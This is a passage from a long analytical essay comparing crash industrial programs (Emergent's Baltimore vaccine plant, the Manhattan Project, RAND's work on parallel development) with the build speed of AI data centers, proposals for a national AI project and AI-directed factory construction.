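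The government also lent people. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and officials asked for 16 military staff to work in quality control at two plants that had not yet hired enough of their own. Emergent BioSolutions was one of the companies that received them.

### The Baltimore plant

On May 24, 2020, the government gave Emergent a $628 million contract to help manufacture the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. Inspectors had found serious problems there the month before, including untrained workers and poor protection against contamination. In June the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the company that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production, but Emergent started making AstraZeneca's vaccine there in late July.

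*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, tells most of this story. Democratic congressional staff wrote it, and they are eager to blame the Trump administration, but they quote extensively from the companies' documents. Emergent reported in the summer of 2020 that most of its temporary workers had little or no pharmaceutical experience. That fall, microbes contaminated seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and AstraZeneca's investigators concluded that poor cleaning was partly responsible.

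In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson found that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of its own vaccine. The government stopped production in April, let Emergent resume work on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine that summer, and ended the contract in November after paying $330 million.

| What happened to Bayview's output | Doses |
|---|---|
| Made before the pause and released by the FDA | About 180 million |
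| Made before the pause and lost to quality failures | About 240 million |
| Expired in quarantine | About 60 million |
| Made after the restart and lost by May 2022 | About 90 million |
| Made after the restart and rejected later | About 135 million |

The last figure comes from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), which puts the total loss at 525 million doses, about three-quarters of the plant's output. The count includes batches that workers abandoned partway through, so not all were finished doses.

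Haste explains why the government and the vaccine companies used a plant they knew had problems, but it doesn't explain all of the problems. An Emergent executive said he had been warning colleagues about quality for a few years, and every batch made after the restart was eventually lost, even though the company had been given months to fix the plant. A slower schedule also would not have stopped employees from removing tags that marked suspect containers, which an outside consultant said they did in February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the building.

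The $330 million was less than 2 percent of what the government had committed to vaccines by March 2021. The lost doses mattered more, particularly to countries still short of vaccine. The United States was better protected, because it expected 400 million of the 487 million doses due by the end of May 2021 to come from Pfizer and Moderna, which did not use Bayview.

Bayview also exposed a weakness in the program's parallel approach, which was that the six vaccine candidates did not have independent supply chains. Two companies had developed separate vaccines but relied on the same building, so one set of bad cleaning practices could ruin both. Novavax and Sanofi also shared a manufacturer, and Moderna and Johnson & Johnson shared one for filling vials.

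### What the successes shared

The table compares the four American programs. Costs are in the dollars of the time.

| Program | Routes | Was the science settled? | Time to first output | Cost | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Three enrichment methods and reactors | No | About 31 months from approval to the first bomb test | $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 | Unused heavy-water plants; plants soon closed |
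| Savannah River | One type of reactor | Mostly | About 36 months from concept to first reactor | $250 million in an early estimate | All five reactors went into use |
| Nuclear aircraft | Two engines | No | No flight in 15 years | $1.04 billion | Nearly all of it, apart from research useful elsewhere |
| Operation Warp Speed | Six vaccines of three types | Partly | Seven months from announcement to first authorization | At least $20 billion by March 2021 | 525 million doses at one plant |

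The three successes had a government customer that kept the same clear goal until the plants were running. They also used established companies, and the government took on much of the financial risk. The nuclear aircraft program had established companies and government money too, so those were not enough. It most clearly lacked a steady goal.

The successful programs differed in how many technical approaches they needed. The Manhattan Project and Warp Speed backed several because nobody could tell which would work first. At Savannah River, DuPont could choose one type of reactor because the basic physics was no longer in doubt. That saved the expense of a second type, but construction was no faster than at Hanford.

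Warp Speed also had less to build than the Manhattan Project. It could use a pharmaceutical industry that already had factories and trained staff, and its fastest vaccines came from companies that had worked on the technology for years. The Manhattan Project had to create most of its industry from scratch. Seven months is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a crash program could build a new kind of factory. Even with an existing industry, Warp Speed was short of plants that could make vaccines reliably.

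## 1958 to 2016: how economists and management researchers explained the result

In the 1950s the U.S. Air Force was paying for missiles and jets unlike any its contractors had built. It took advice from RAND, a research organization whose economists studied how such projects turned out. The economists used the Manhattan Project to illustrate the value of pursuing several methods at once, but recommended a cheaper strategy than the one Groves had followed.

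### Why RAND distrusted early estimates

RAND's evidence came mostly from aircraft. Klein, Meckling and Mesthene (1958), in *Military Research and Development Policies*, examined many postwar fighters and bombers, most postwar engines and every postwar bombing-navigation system. Few of these projects went as planned. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, described six fighters. Four ended up with different engines than planned, and five needed extensive airframe changes.

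Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared the earliest and latest estimates of production cost for 22 aircraft and missiles. Technical experts sorted these by how large an advance each attempted. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the number ordered, so the table gives two averages for each group.

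| Technical advance | Systems | Latest cost estimate divided by earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 or 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 or 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 or 3.4 |

Bush's construction estimates for K-25 and Hanford were too low by factors of about 3 and 3.4, roughly as inaccurate as the estimates for later weapons that attempted a large advance.

One analyst calculated that the ten most ambitious systems cost between 1.0 and 14.7 times their early estimates. Because the error varied so much, planners could not correct for it by multiplying every estimate by the same factor. The Air Force therefore could not tell from early estimates which of two designs would be cheaper.

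Schedules slipped too, with ten of the systems taking an average of 1.5 times as long as predicted. Performance usually came closer to the plan, because contractors faced stiffer penalties for missing performance targets. Groves gave priority to the schedule instead, coming close to the date Bush had forecast and letting the cost rise.

### Starting several routes and cutting the list

In *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (1958), Burton Klein and William Meckling advised developers to begin with a course that leaves many alternatives open and to narrow the choice as the work proceeds. They contrasted Mr. Optimizer, who looks for the best design at the outset, with Mr. Skeptic, who commits money in stages and reviews what he knows before each one.

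Whether Mr. Skeptic does better depends on how early the uncertainty shrinks. Klein imagined a system that costs $100 million to develop. If the developer learns nothing useful until he has spent all $100 million, he may as well back the design with the best estimate. If he can learn most of what he needs by spending $15 million or $20 million, he should start several designs and drop the weak ones. Klein thought the second situation was much more common. With jet engines, it was usually fairly clear which would turn out well after developers had spent a third to a half of the money.

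*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) lists the conditions that favor parallel development: the developer is attempting a large advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

The Manhattan Project met the first two conditions but not the third. A diffusion plant without a barrier could not show how well it would separate uranium, and the project had no time to wait for small plants to find out. Lenfle quotes Groves as saying in October 1942 that if one method was good and another promising, the project should "build both", by which he meant full-scale plants. Groves was paying to have the plants partly built by the time the laboratory results arrived, which would have been on the same dates either way.

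The contrast is only partial. The project dropped the centrifuge before building a plant for it, and it tested two barriers on a small scale before choosing one, much as Mr. Skeptic would have. According to a RAND summary of Nelson's study, developing several systems completely may also be a good strategy sometimes.

Frederic Scherer, an economist then at Harvard studying weapons programs, thought RAND exaggerated how unpredictable development was. In a comment printed with Klein's paper, he guessed that difficulties that were both unforeseeable and unavoidable caused less than 30 percent of the overruns his group had studied. He attributed the rest to sales pitches, changed plans, shortages of money and slow decisions. He also warned that extra routes spread the best engineers thinly and can give managers more choices than they have time to evaluate. Klein replied that mistakes are easier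 to recognize afterward.

Scherer's objection weakens the case for extra routes less than it first appears to, because a second route offers some protection against both avoidable problems, such as the dirty oil at Y-12, and problems few people could have predicted, such as how strongly xenon would absorb neutrons. It doesn't protect against a mistake that affects both routes. But if most failures are avoidable, careful inspection may be a much cheaper precaution than another plant.

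### The arithmetic of extra routes

Suppose a builder has *n* routes, each with probability *p* of working, and they succeed or fail independently. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the earlier example of three routes at 40 percent each, the chance is 78.4 percent.

Extra routes can also bring the first success forward. Suppose every route is certain to work but will take between 24 and 48 months, with all durations equally likely. One route takes 36 months on average. With three routes, the finishing dates divide the 24-month range into four gaps that average 6 months each, so the first success comes at month 30 on average. For *n* routes, the expected time is 24 + 24/(*n* + 1) months.

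| Routes | Chance that at least one works (*p* = 40%) | Gain from the last route added | Expected time to first success, if all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0 points | 36 months |
| 2 | 64.0% | 24.0 points | 32 months |
| 3 | 78.4% | 14.4 points | 30 months |
| 4 | 87.0% | 8.6 points | 28.8 months |
| 5 | 92.2% | 5.2 points | 28 months |

Both benefits shrink quickly. According to Lenfle, RAND researchers concluded that there was little to gain beyond three or four routes.

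The two columns also rest on different assumptions, and combining them shrinks the time saving. If each of three routes has a 40 percent chance of working, usually only one or two will. When at least one works, the first success arrives after about 34 months on average, only two months sooner than with a single successful route. Adding routes that may well fail therefore mainly raises the chance of success and saves little time.

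Shared causes of failure reduce the benefit further. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a problem that ruins every route, such as a badly wrong estimate of how much uranium a bomb needs. Each route's overall chance of success is still 40 percent if it works 53.3 percent of the time when that problem does not occur. Three routes then have a 67 percent chance of at least one success instead of 78 percent, and adding more routes cannot raise that chance above 75 percent.

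Delays can have shared causes too. If half of the 24-month range comes from a shortage that affects all three routes equally, the first finishes at month 33 on average instead of month 30. The routes may also slow one another down. If competition for electricians and magnet coils adds six months to each, the first finishes at month 36, and the builder has paid for three plants without saving any time.

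These formulas therefore give a best case for the Manhattan Project, whose plants drew on the same workers and suppliers and relied on the same uncertain estimates of how much material a bomb needed.

### When another route is worth its price

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out in full Nelson's example of a new fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one plane, choosing a good design if it has found one.

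| Prototypes at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Price of each month saved by the last prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | – |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | Nothing; total cost falls |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.6 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.8 million |

The second prototype pays for itself by making an expensive poor design less likely. Each additional prototype saves less time at a higher price. Nelson assumed that saving a month was worth $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. If a month were worth $3 million, the Air Force should build four.

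Scherer points out that Nelson left out an alternative, which is to test one prototype at a time and stop at the first good one. With a limit of three prototypes, this costs $80.4 million and takes 65.7 months on average, making it cheaper but slower than every option in the table.

Groves's approach would skip the prototypes and fully develop three fighters from the start. Assuming, generously, that this caused no rework, it would cost $240 million and take 26.5 months. That is 20 months faster than the three-prototype plan, at an extra cost of about $7.5 million per month saved. This is far too expensive at Nelson's value of $1 million a month, but it could be worthwhile for a government that expects a month's delay to cost far more.

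This relationship is called the time-cost tradeoff. A developer can finish sooner by adding people, overlapping steps or running parallel routes, but each further month saved tends to cost more than the one before. In symbols, Scherer's developer chooses a finishing date *T* to maximize

∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t* − *C*(*T*),

where the integral runs from *T* to the last date the developer cares about. Here *v*(*t*) is the benefit per month from the finished product, *r* is a discount rate that gives later benefits less weight, and *C*(*T*) is the cost of finishing by *T*. The developer should keep paying for speed until saving one more month would cost as much as a month of benefits is worth.

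The benefits of a wartime bomb could stop suddenly. A diffusion plant that started in October 1945 would have contributed nothing to the war, however cheaply it was built. The project's leaders did not know when the war would end, so they had reason to pay heavily to finish even a few months sooner.

Scherer also found a case for adding routes later. In an example with many possible experiments, each with only a 5 percent chance of success, the cheapest plan was to run 6 in the first period and, as long as all had failed, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the periods that followed. The search widens as failures accumulate, whereas Klein and Meckling advised narrowing it. Groves did something similar when he approved S-50 after Y-12 and K-25 had run into trouble.

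Not everyone accepted that speed costs more. Scherer recalls General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisting that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Offices, managers and idle equipment cost money for as long as a project lasts, so Schriever could be right about projects that waste time.

Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated how cost varied with completion time for 459 oil and gas projects. About 88 percent could have been both faster and cheaper, and only 12 percent showed a tradeoff between speed and cost. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. This is good evidence that many ordinary projects could be built faster without costing more, but weaker evidence about the Manhattan Project, because oil companies mostly build with technology they already understand. Better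 scheduling might have sped up K-25's construction at no extra cost, but it would not have produced the diffusion barrier the plant needed.

### Events missing from the plan

In Nelson's example, the Air Force knows that a design will turn out either good or poor, and knows the odds. But builders of a new kind of plant may face events they have not thought of. According to Lenfle, the parallel approach disappeared from writing on project management in the late 1960s, and the researchers who later rediscovered it while studying unforeseen events did not refer to RAND's work.

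In *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (2002), Pich, Loch and De Meyer distinguish three strategies. Instructionism means writing a plan, with instructions for what to do if certain things go wrong. Learning means revising the plan as the work reveals new facts. Selectionism means trying several solutions and keeping the best, which is close to the parallel approach.

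They describe a contingency plan as a rule that assigns an action to each signal the team may receive. The rule works if the team's list of possible events includes everything that could seriously affect the result, and if the team understands what its actions will do. When an unlisted event occurs, the plan has no action for it, and a more detailed version will not help. The team then has to learn or have another solution available.

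A later paper by the same researchers, *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006), describes a plant where this happened. Circored was a first-of-a-kind plant for processing iron ore. Its builders had tested the technology in a small laboratory prototype and prepared detailed lists of risks. Startup began well in February 1999, but a series of problems followed, most of them not on the lists. For each repair, workers had to cool the plant, remove explosive hydrogen and reheat it, which took days. The plant did not reach full operation until March 2001.

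Circored resembles Y-12, where operators also fixed one fault only to find the next. But after a year of surprises, Circored's managers had lost credibility with their board, and the companies replaced them. Learning from failures requires backers who will tolerate them. The war and secrecy gave Groves that tolerance, so he could shut down a new racetrack for rebuilding without explaining himself to shareholders or the public.

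Selectionism among the three Hanford reactors would not have solved the xenon problem, because all three had the same design. The operators had to learn what was happening, and the spare tubes gave them a way to respond. The project needed both to pursue several routes and to learn within each one, because the two protect against different things.

Learning is also hard to rush. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that British fertility clinics that accumulated experience faster had lower success rates, especially if they mainly treated complex cases. Clinics are very different from reactors, but the result suggests that operators may learn less from ten plants started together than from ten started one after another.

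### Lenfle's correction

*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, by William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom, defines a parallel strategy as pursuing distinct approaches to one task when "successful completion of any one would satisfy the task requirements". S-50 did not fit this definition because it could enrich uranium only slightly. A manager looking for one approach that could do the whole task would have rejected the plant, as Groves's advisers did in early 1943.

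Lenfle argued in 2011 that earlier writers had misdescribed the project as a race in which managers pick a winner. He pointed out that in 1944 its leaders also added a route by approving S-50, combined routes by linking the enrichment plants, and moved people at Los Alamos from the uranium and plutonium guns to implosion.

The project's managers also tried to keep canceled work recoverable. When Oppenheimer stopped part of the plutonium-gun program in July 1944, he told Groves that the laboratory should be able to restart it at any time in the next month with a delay of no more than a month. He thought the measurements that had ruled out the gun might still be wrong. A model in which managers either keep or drop each route leaves out this small precaution.

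The three plants could be combined because they all processed uranium and were otherwise largely independent. One plant's product could become another's feed without redesigning the machinery. Plutonium could not go into a racetrack to improve the uranium output, so the uranium and plutonium routes stayed separate. Builders who pay for two methods can't assume they will be able to combine them.

Lenfle is right that picking one winner is a poor description of the project, but his dates and his estimate of the benefit are less convincing. He puts the change from competing methods to combined ones in mid-1944, but Groves had decided in August 1943 that K-25 would enrich uranium only partway and leave the rest to Y-12. Lenfle also thinks using the diffusion plants to feed Y-12 very probably saved the uranium route. That is plausible for K-25, but the official estimate is that S-50 saved only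 about a week.

### What one project can establish

Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project because it was already the standard example of the parallel approach. A single case can refute a general claim, such as the claim that parallel routes must compete until one wins, but it cannot show how often combining routes works or whether a typical builder should pay for a third route.

Suppose a reader thinks programs of this kind are equally likely to have a success rate of 30 percent or 90 percent. Learning of one success makes the 90 percent rate three times as likely as the 30 percent rate, but only if the reader would also have heard about a failure.

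RAND's roughly fifty case studies were much better evidence than a single case, but Klein did not choose them at random. His group began its comparison of companies' development methods with highly successful companies because they were more willing to provide information. Klein thought the best programs started with loose goals, tested equipment early and tried several approaches to difficult problems. Without a comparable group of unsuccessful companies, he could not tell whether those habits caused the success.

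Evidence about how a particular step worked is easier to apply elsewhere than evidence about why the whole project succeeded. Richer feed increased Y-12's output for physical reasons that would hold in any similar plant, whatever the project's outcome. It is harder to show that the project succeeded because it had several routes, since it also had money, priority ratings, experienced companies and a steady goal.

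*When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (2016) compares the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the U.S. Navy's program to launch missiles from submarines. People often call both radical innovations, but Polaris's managers focused on controlling the design process, while the Manhattan Project's leaders explored several solutions at once. Both programs delivered their weapons, so an ambitious weapons program can succeed without exploring several solutions at once.

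## 2024 to 2026: the speed of AI data-center construction and proposals for a national AI project

AI companies are now building some of the world's largest industrial sites, data centers full of chips for training and running AI models. Two of these data centers went from first groundwork to operation in less time than Y-12's builders needed to get a racetrack ready for its failed first trial. Data centers are the best current evidence of how fast a well-funded builder can go, but their builders know before they start that the design works.

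### The first Colossus

Over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI started Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk as saying that the job took 122 days "from start to finish". For a similar project, 16 months would normally count as very impressive, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

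xAI saved much of that time by not constructing a building. Musk first heard an estimate of 18 to 24 months, according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*, so the company looked for a vacant factory and found one that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012. In most of the United States the shell of a data center alone takes 18 to 24 months, as Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* The equipment also arrived in standard racks that crews could install quickly. NVIDIA says training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor.

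Electricity came more slowly. Converge Digest's *xAI Activates Project Colossus in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* reports a plan for 50 megawatts by August 2024 and 150 megawatts later. The research institute Epoch AI, which tracks data centers with satellite images and permits, estimates in *Colossus 1* that 100,000 chips needed 139 megawatts. xAI used gas turbines to get power sooner. Environmental groups have challenged it in court for running them without permits, according to Baxtel's *xAI*.

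As with S-50, the number of days depends on the starting date. Epoch dates the first work, a new road on the site, to April 24, which makes the total 131 days. The difference is much larger for xAI's next site, Colossus 2. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* cites a company filing that gives 91 days for the first cluster, while Epoch's dates give 233 days from the start of land clearing to the first operation.

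### Build times at four sites

The dates in this table come from Epoch AI's entries for Colossus 1, *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* in Indiana and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* in Texas. The megawatt figures cover only the computing equipment. The last column also includes cooling and other overhead, using the standard allowances in Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

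| Site | Work began | First large capacity | Time to one gigawatt in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (existing factory) | April 24, 2024 | 139 MW after 4 months | Not planned |
| Colossus 2 (existing warehouse) | February 28, 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 13 to 16 months |
| New Carlisle (empty land) | February 9, 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | About 25 months |
| Abilene (empty land) | May 31, 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | About 29 months |

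The two sites with an existing building started much sooner than the two on empty land. But xAI built both of the faster sites, so their speed could have come from the existing buildings, the way the company works, or both. Across a larger group of sites, Epoch found times from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

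These are estimates, and Epoch expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 percent of the time. It has published two power figures for Colossus 2, 946 and 1,246 megawatts.

### Copies of a known design

The Abilene data center has eight buildings of 103 megawatts each. The first took 16 months from land clearing, and the other seven followed over the next 13 months. Crews worked on several buildings at once, so capacity grew quickly even if no building went up faster than the first.

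It is hard to tell whether the later buildings went up faster. Epoch sometimes dates a building by assuming that it will take as long as an earlier one, so those dates can't be used to measure learning. Permits and company statements suggest there was little learning at Abilene. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer, Crusoe, finished the first two buildings 12 months after starting on their structures, the fastest time Cleanview has measured. Crusoe began the third and fourth in March 2025 and planned to finish in a year, but they were still not online in June 2026. (Epoch estimates that they came online in late May.) In April, Epoch pushed back its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

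Unlike data-center builders, who install chips already known to work, Groves's contractors built K-25 before anyone could make its barrier. B Reactor's operators discovered the xenon effect by running the reactor. Data-center construction is closer to the work on the 21 racks at S-50 and the Y-12 extension, where crews copied something that already existed. Building a data center in 16 months therefore does not show that a first-of-a-kind chemical plant could be built as fast.

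Abilene's one unproven part is its large on-site power plant, where some of the trouble occurred. According to Cleanview, problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

### What now sets the pace

The wait for electricity usually determines how soon a data center can open. Lovely gives a national average wait of four years for power, roughly twice the time it takes to build the shell. In Northern Virginia the wait for a grid connection has grown from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped taking requests.

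Developers can build their own power plants instead, but they have to wait for turbines. Lead times for the efficient turbines that most gas plants use have reached seven years. The three main manufacturers lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s and don't plan to expand much. Crusoe bought 29 turbines derived from jet engines, but the wait for those also grew as other developers bought them.

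On-site power is also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive says the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical data center without chips. Cleanview points out that New Carlisle, which uses the grid, reached a gigawatt before Abilene. That is a fair criticism of Abilene but a weak argument against on-site power in general, because Amazon started New Carlisle almost four months earlier, and Colossus 2, which relied on turbines, reached a gigawatt faster than either.

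Other shortages would remain even with enough turbines:

| Input | Evidence of a shortage |
|---|---|
| Transformers | Waits of 128 to 144 weeks |
| Switchgear | Waits of 45 to 80 weeks |
| Construction workers | 439,000 too few across the industry |
| Memory chips | High-bandwidth memory "becoming a binding constraint" |

The first three rows come from Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Introl sells services to data-center builders, so its figures deserve some caution. The last row comes from the Federal Reserve (2026), which notes that two Korean companies make about 70 percent of the world's main type of memory chip.

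Suppliers have good reason not to build more factories. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that a new turbine or transformer factory pays for itself only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. Groves dealt with this by having the government buy equipment for his suppliers. A data-center company could make a similar offer, but it would itself have to believe that demand will last.

Local consent varies widely. Texas approved a 360-megawatt power plant at Abilene six days after Crusoe applied. In March 2026, New Mexico's state land office blocked a gas pipeline for another OpenAI site, and New Jersey officials have repeatedly refused an air permit for a Microsoft supplier's power plant. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. At Oak Ridge,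 the Army took possession of the land a week after Patterson authorized the acquisition.

### More money than the Manhattan Project

As a share of national output, spending on AI infrastructure has already passed the Manhattan Project's peak of about 0.4 percent, though by how much depends on what is counted.

| Measure | Share of US output | Multiple of the wartime peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment in the United States, first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 2 |
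| All US investment in computing infrastructure, same quarter | 1.5% | About 4 |
| Capital spending of five American cloud companies, same quarter | 2% | 5 |
| Worldwide AI capital spending, 2026 | 3% | More than 7 |

The first two figures come from Juniewicz's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026), the third from Matthew Klein's *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (2026), and the fourth from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

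The first is the fairest comparison, because the others include ordinary computing or construction abroad. It is still inexact, because Epoch attributes to AI all computer spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend, and because much of the money buys imported chips, whereas the Manhattan Project bought mostly American labor and equipment.

Spending is also growing quickly. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold (2026) expects the 14 largest data-center operators to spend nearly $750 billion in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025. Yet the waits for grid connections and turbines have grown longer, partly because so many buyers are bidding for them.

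### Epoch's estimate for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power such a program could assemble. They assumed the government would start the project, pool private companies' chips, and spend about the same share of economic output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak.

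In July 2025, their answer was a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run at the time, and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They reached this answer in two ways.

Berg and Ho based one estimate on a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside 20 percent for costs other than hardware and assumed that a dollar would buy 30 percent more computing each year. Running the resulting chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed would give 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The annual budget is 0.8 percent of national output, the share they give for NASA's spending at the height of Apollo. The Manhattan Project's share was 0.4 percent, which would buy half as much computing.

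The other way extended the growth of Nvidia's sales. It gave the United States the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a measure that counts newer chips according to their speed. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

27 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹.

That matches the headline figure, although Berg and Ho's text gives about 3 × 10²⁹ at this step.

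They estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and assumed as a worst case that all of it had to be in one place. A power plant of more than 3 gigawatts has usually taken about five years to build. They thought the government could avoid that wait with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it put its orders ahead of other customers', much as Groves did with AAA ratings. The government could claim turbines from the 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already planned for 2027, or take electricity from existing plants near sites such as Abilene. They concluded that chips would run short before power did.

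The power figure looks much too low. It allows about 270 watts for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 and Abilene have more than 800, even with newer and more efficient chips. At 800 watts each, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts. The figure seems to be low mainly because Berg and Ho assumed that chips running at 40 percent of top speed would draw only 40 percent of full power. Epoch now says that data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, and a builder has to provide enough power for the peak. Chips will improve by the end of 2027, but Epoch's projections for Hyperion, a Meta site due in 2028, still imply about 440 watts for each H100-equivalent, or 12 gigawatts for the whole project, which is more than the planned gas plants could supply.

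### How 2026 has compared

The United States is ahead of Berg and Ho's forecast for AI investment and chips, even without a national project. American AI investment reached the 0.8 percent of output they assumed in early 2026. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch expected the total to roughly triple again in 2026. The United States will probably have the equivalent of 27 million H100s well before the end of 2027.

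Those chips are spread across many companies and sites. OpenAI, the user Epoch knows most about, had only about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 96 data centers in Epoch's database have a total of 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment, but the largest have about 1 gigawatt each. The largest upcoming one, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

The record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months, and Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If the trend holds, the record will reach 27 million in early 2029, after between four and five more doublings. The record for power doubles every ten months and would pass even the low figure of 7.4 gigawatts at about the same time. A single-site project by the end of 2027 would have to beat both trends by more than a year, and satellite images show nobody building a site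 close to that size.

### Would a national project build faster?

Berg and Ho think a national project could bring large training runs forward by about two years. They attribute roughly one of those years to pooling alone, which would give the largest project four or five times as much computing without any construction. This is the most convincing part of their case, at least if training can be spread over many sites, because it doesn't depend on turbines.

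*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the Army could help with construction by speeding up contracting, guarding the sites, and calling up Reserve and National Guard units for short surges of work on data centers and power plants. Contracting help might save some time. The surges would probably add less, because many reservists with useful trades already work in those trades as civilians, and calling up an electrician takes her away from another site.

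The Defense Production Act has the same limitation. It would help an AI project get turbines ahead of ordinary utilities and factories. But priority over other AI companies would gain a national project little, since it would already have absorbed them, and the Act could not quickly increase the number of turbines. The government might help more with grid connections and permits, which are often delayed because someone has yet to make a decision. However, overriding local opposition would cause a political backlash that Groves largely avoided because of wartime secrecy.

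Some opponents doubt that the United States would win a construction race. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that data centers and power plants are the kind of large projects China does best. They cite Chinese plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and say that China adds five times as much generating capacity a year as the United States. They prefer an open, civilian program modeled on Apollo, with heavy investment in energy. Such a program might build more in the long run, but new nuclear plants would not help meet a 2027 deadline.

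Berg and Ho raise two problems. A war, for example over Taiwan, might lead the government to start a national project but could also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also usually work up to a very large training run through a series of smaller ones, each of which takes time, so a project that had all its chips and power by the end of 2027 might still not be ready to use them together.

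## 2025 to 2026: what the precedent implies for factories and laboratories built under AI direction

A national AI project would use construction to improve AI, but AI could also speed up construction. AI systems could design many pilot plants, factories and laboratories, buy the equipment, and direct the people and machines that build them. If this AI-directed facility replication worked well, the world's physical capacity might grow much faster than it does now.

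Few people doubt that AI can save some time on drawings, orders and schedules, but people disagree about whether it could remove most of the time needed to build a new kind of plant, and then build copies nearly as fast as anyone wanted them. The Manhattan Project is a useful test because its builders already had money and high priority ratings, and faced little local opposition. They still lost months, some to ignorance or poor coordination, which AI might have reduced, and others to machining parts, pouring concrete and waiting.

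### The case for an industrial explosion

The fullest version of the claim comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They expect the loop to start after AI can do most intellectual work, because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect and manufacturers would need years to produce millions of copies of even a perfect robot.

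In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise each of them in real time and adjust the whole site's plan as work progressed. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and in the third, extremely small machines take over much of the construction. Only the first stage resembles Oak Ridge, where people did most of the work.

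Davidson and Hadshar think AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, once. They get a factor of two from making average workers as productive as the best, three from running average firms like the best, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. (The product is 12, which they round down.)

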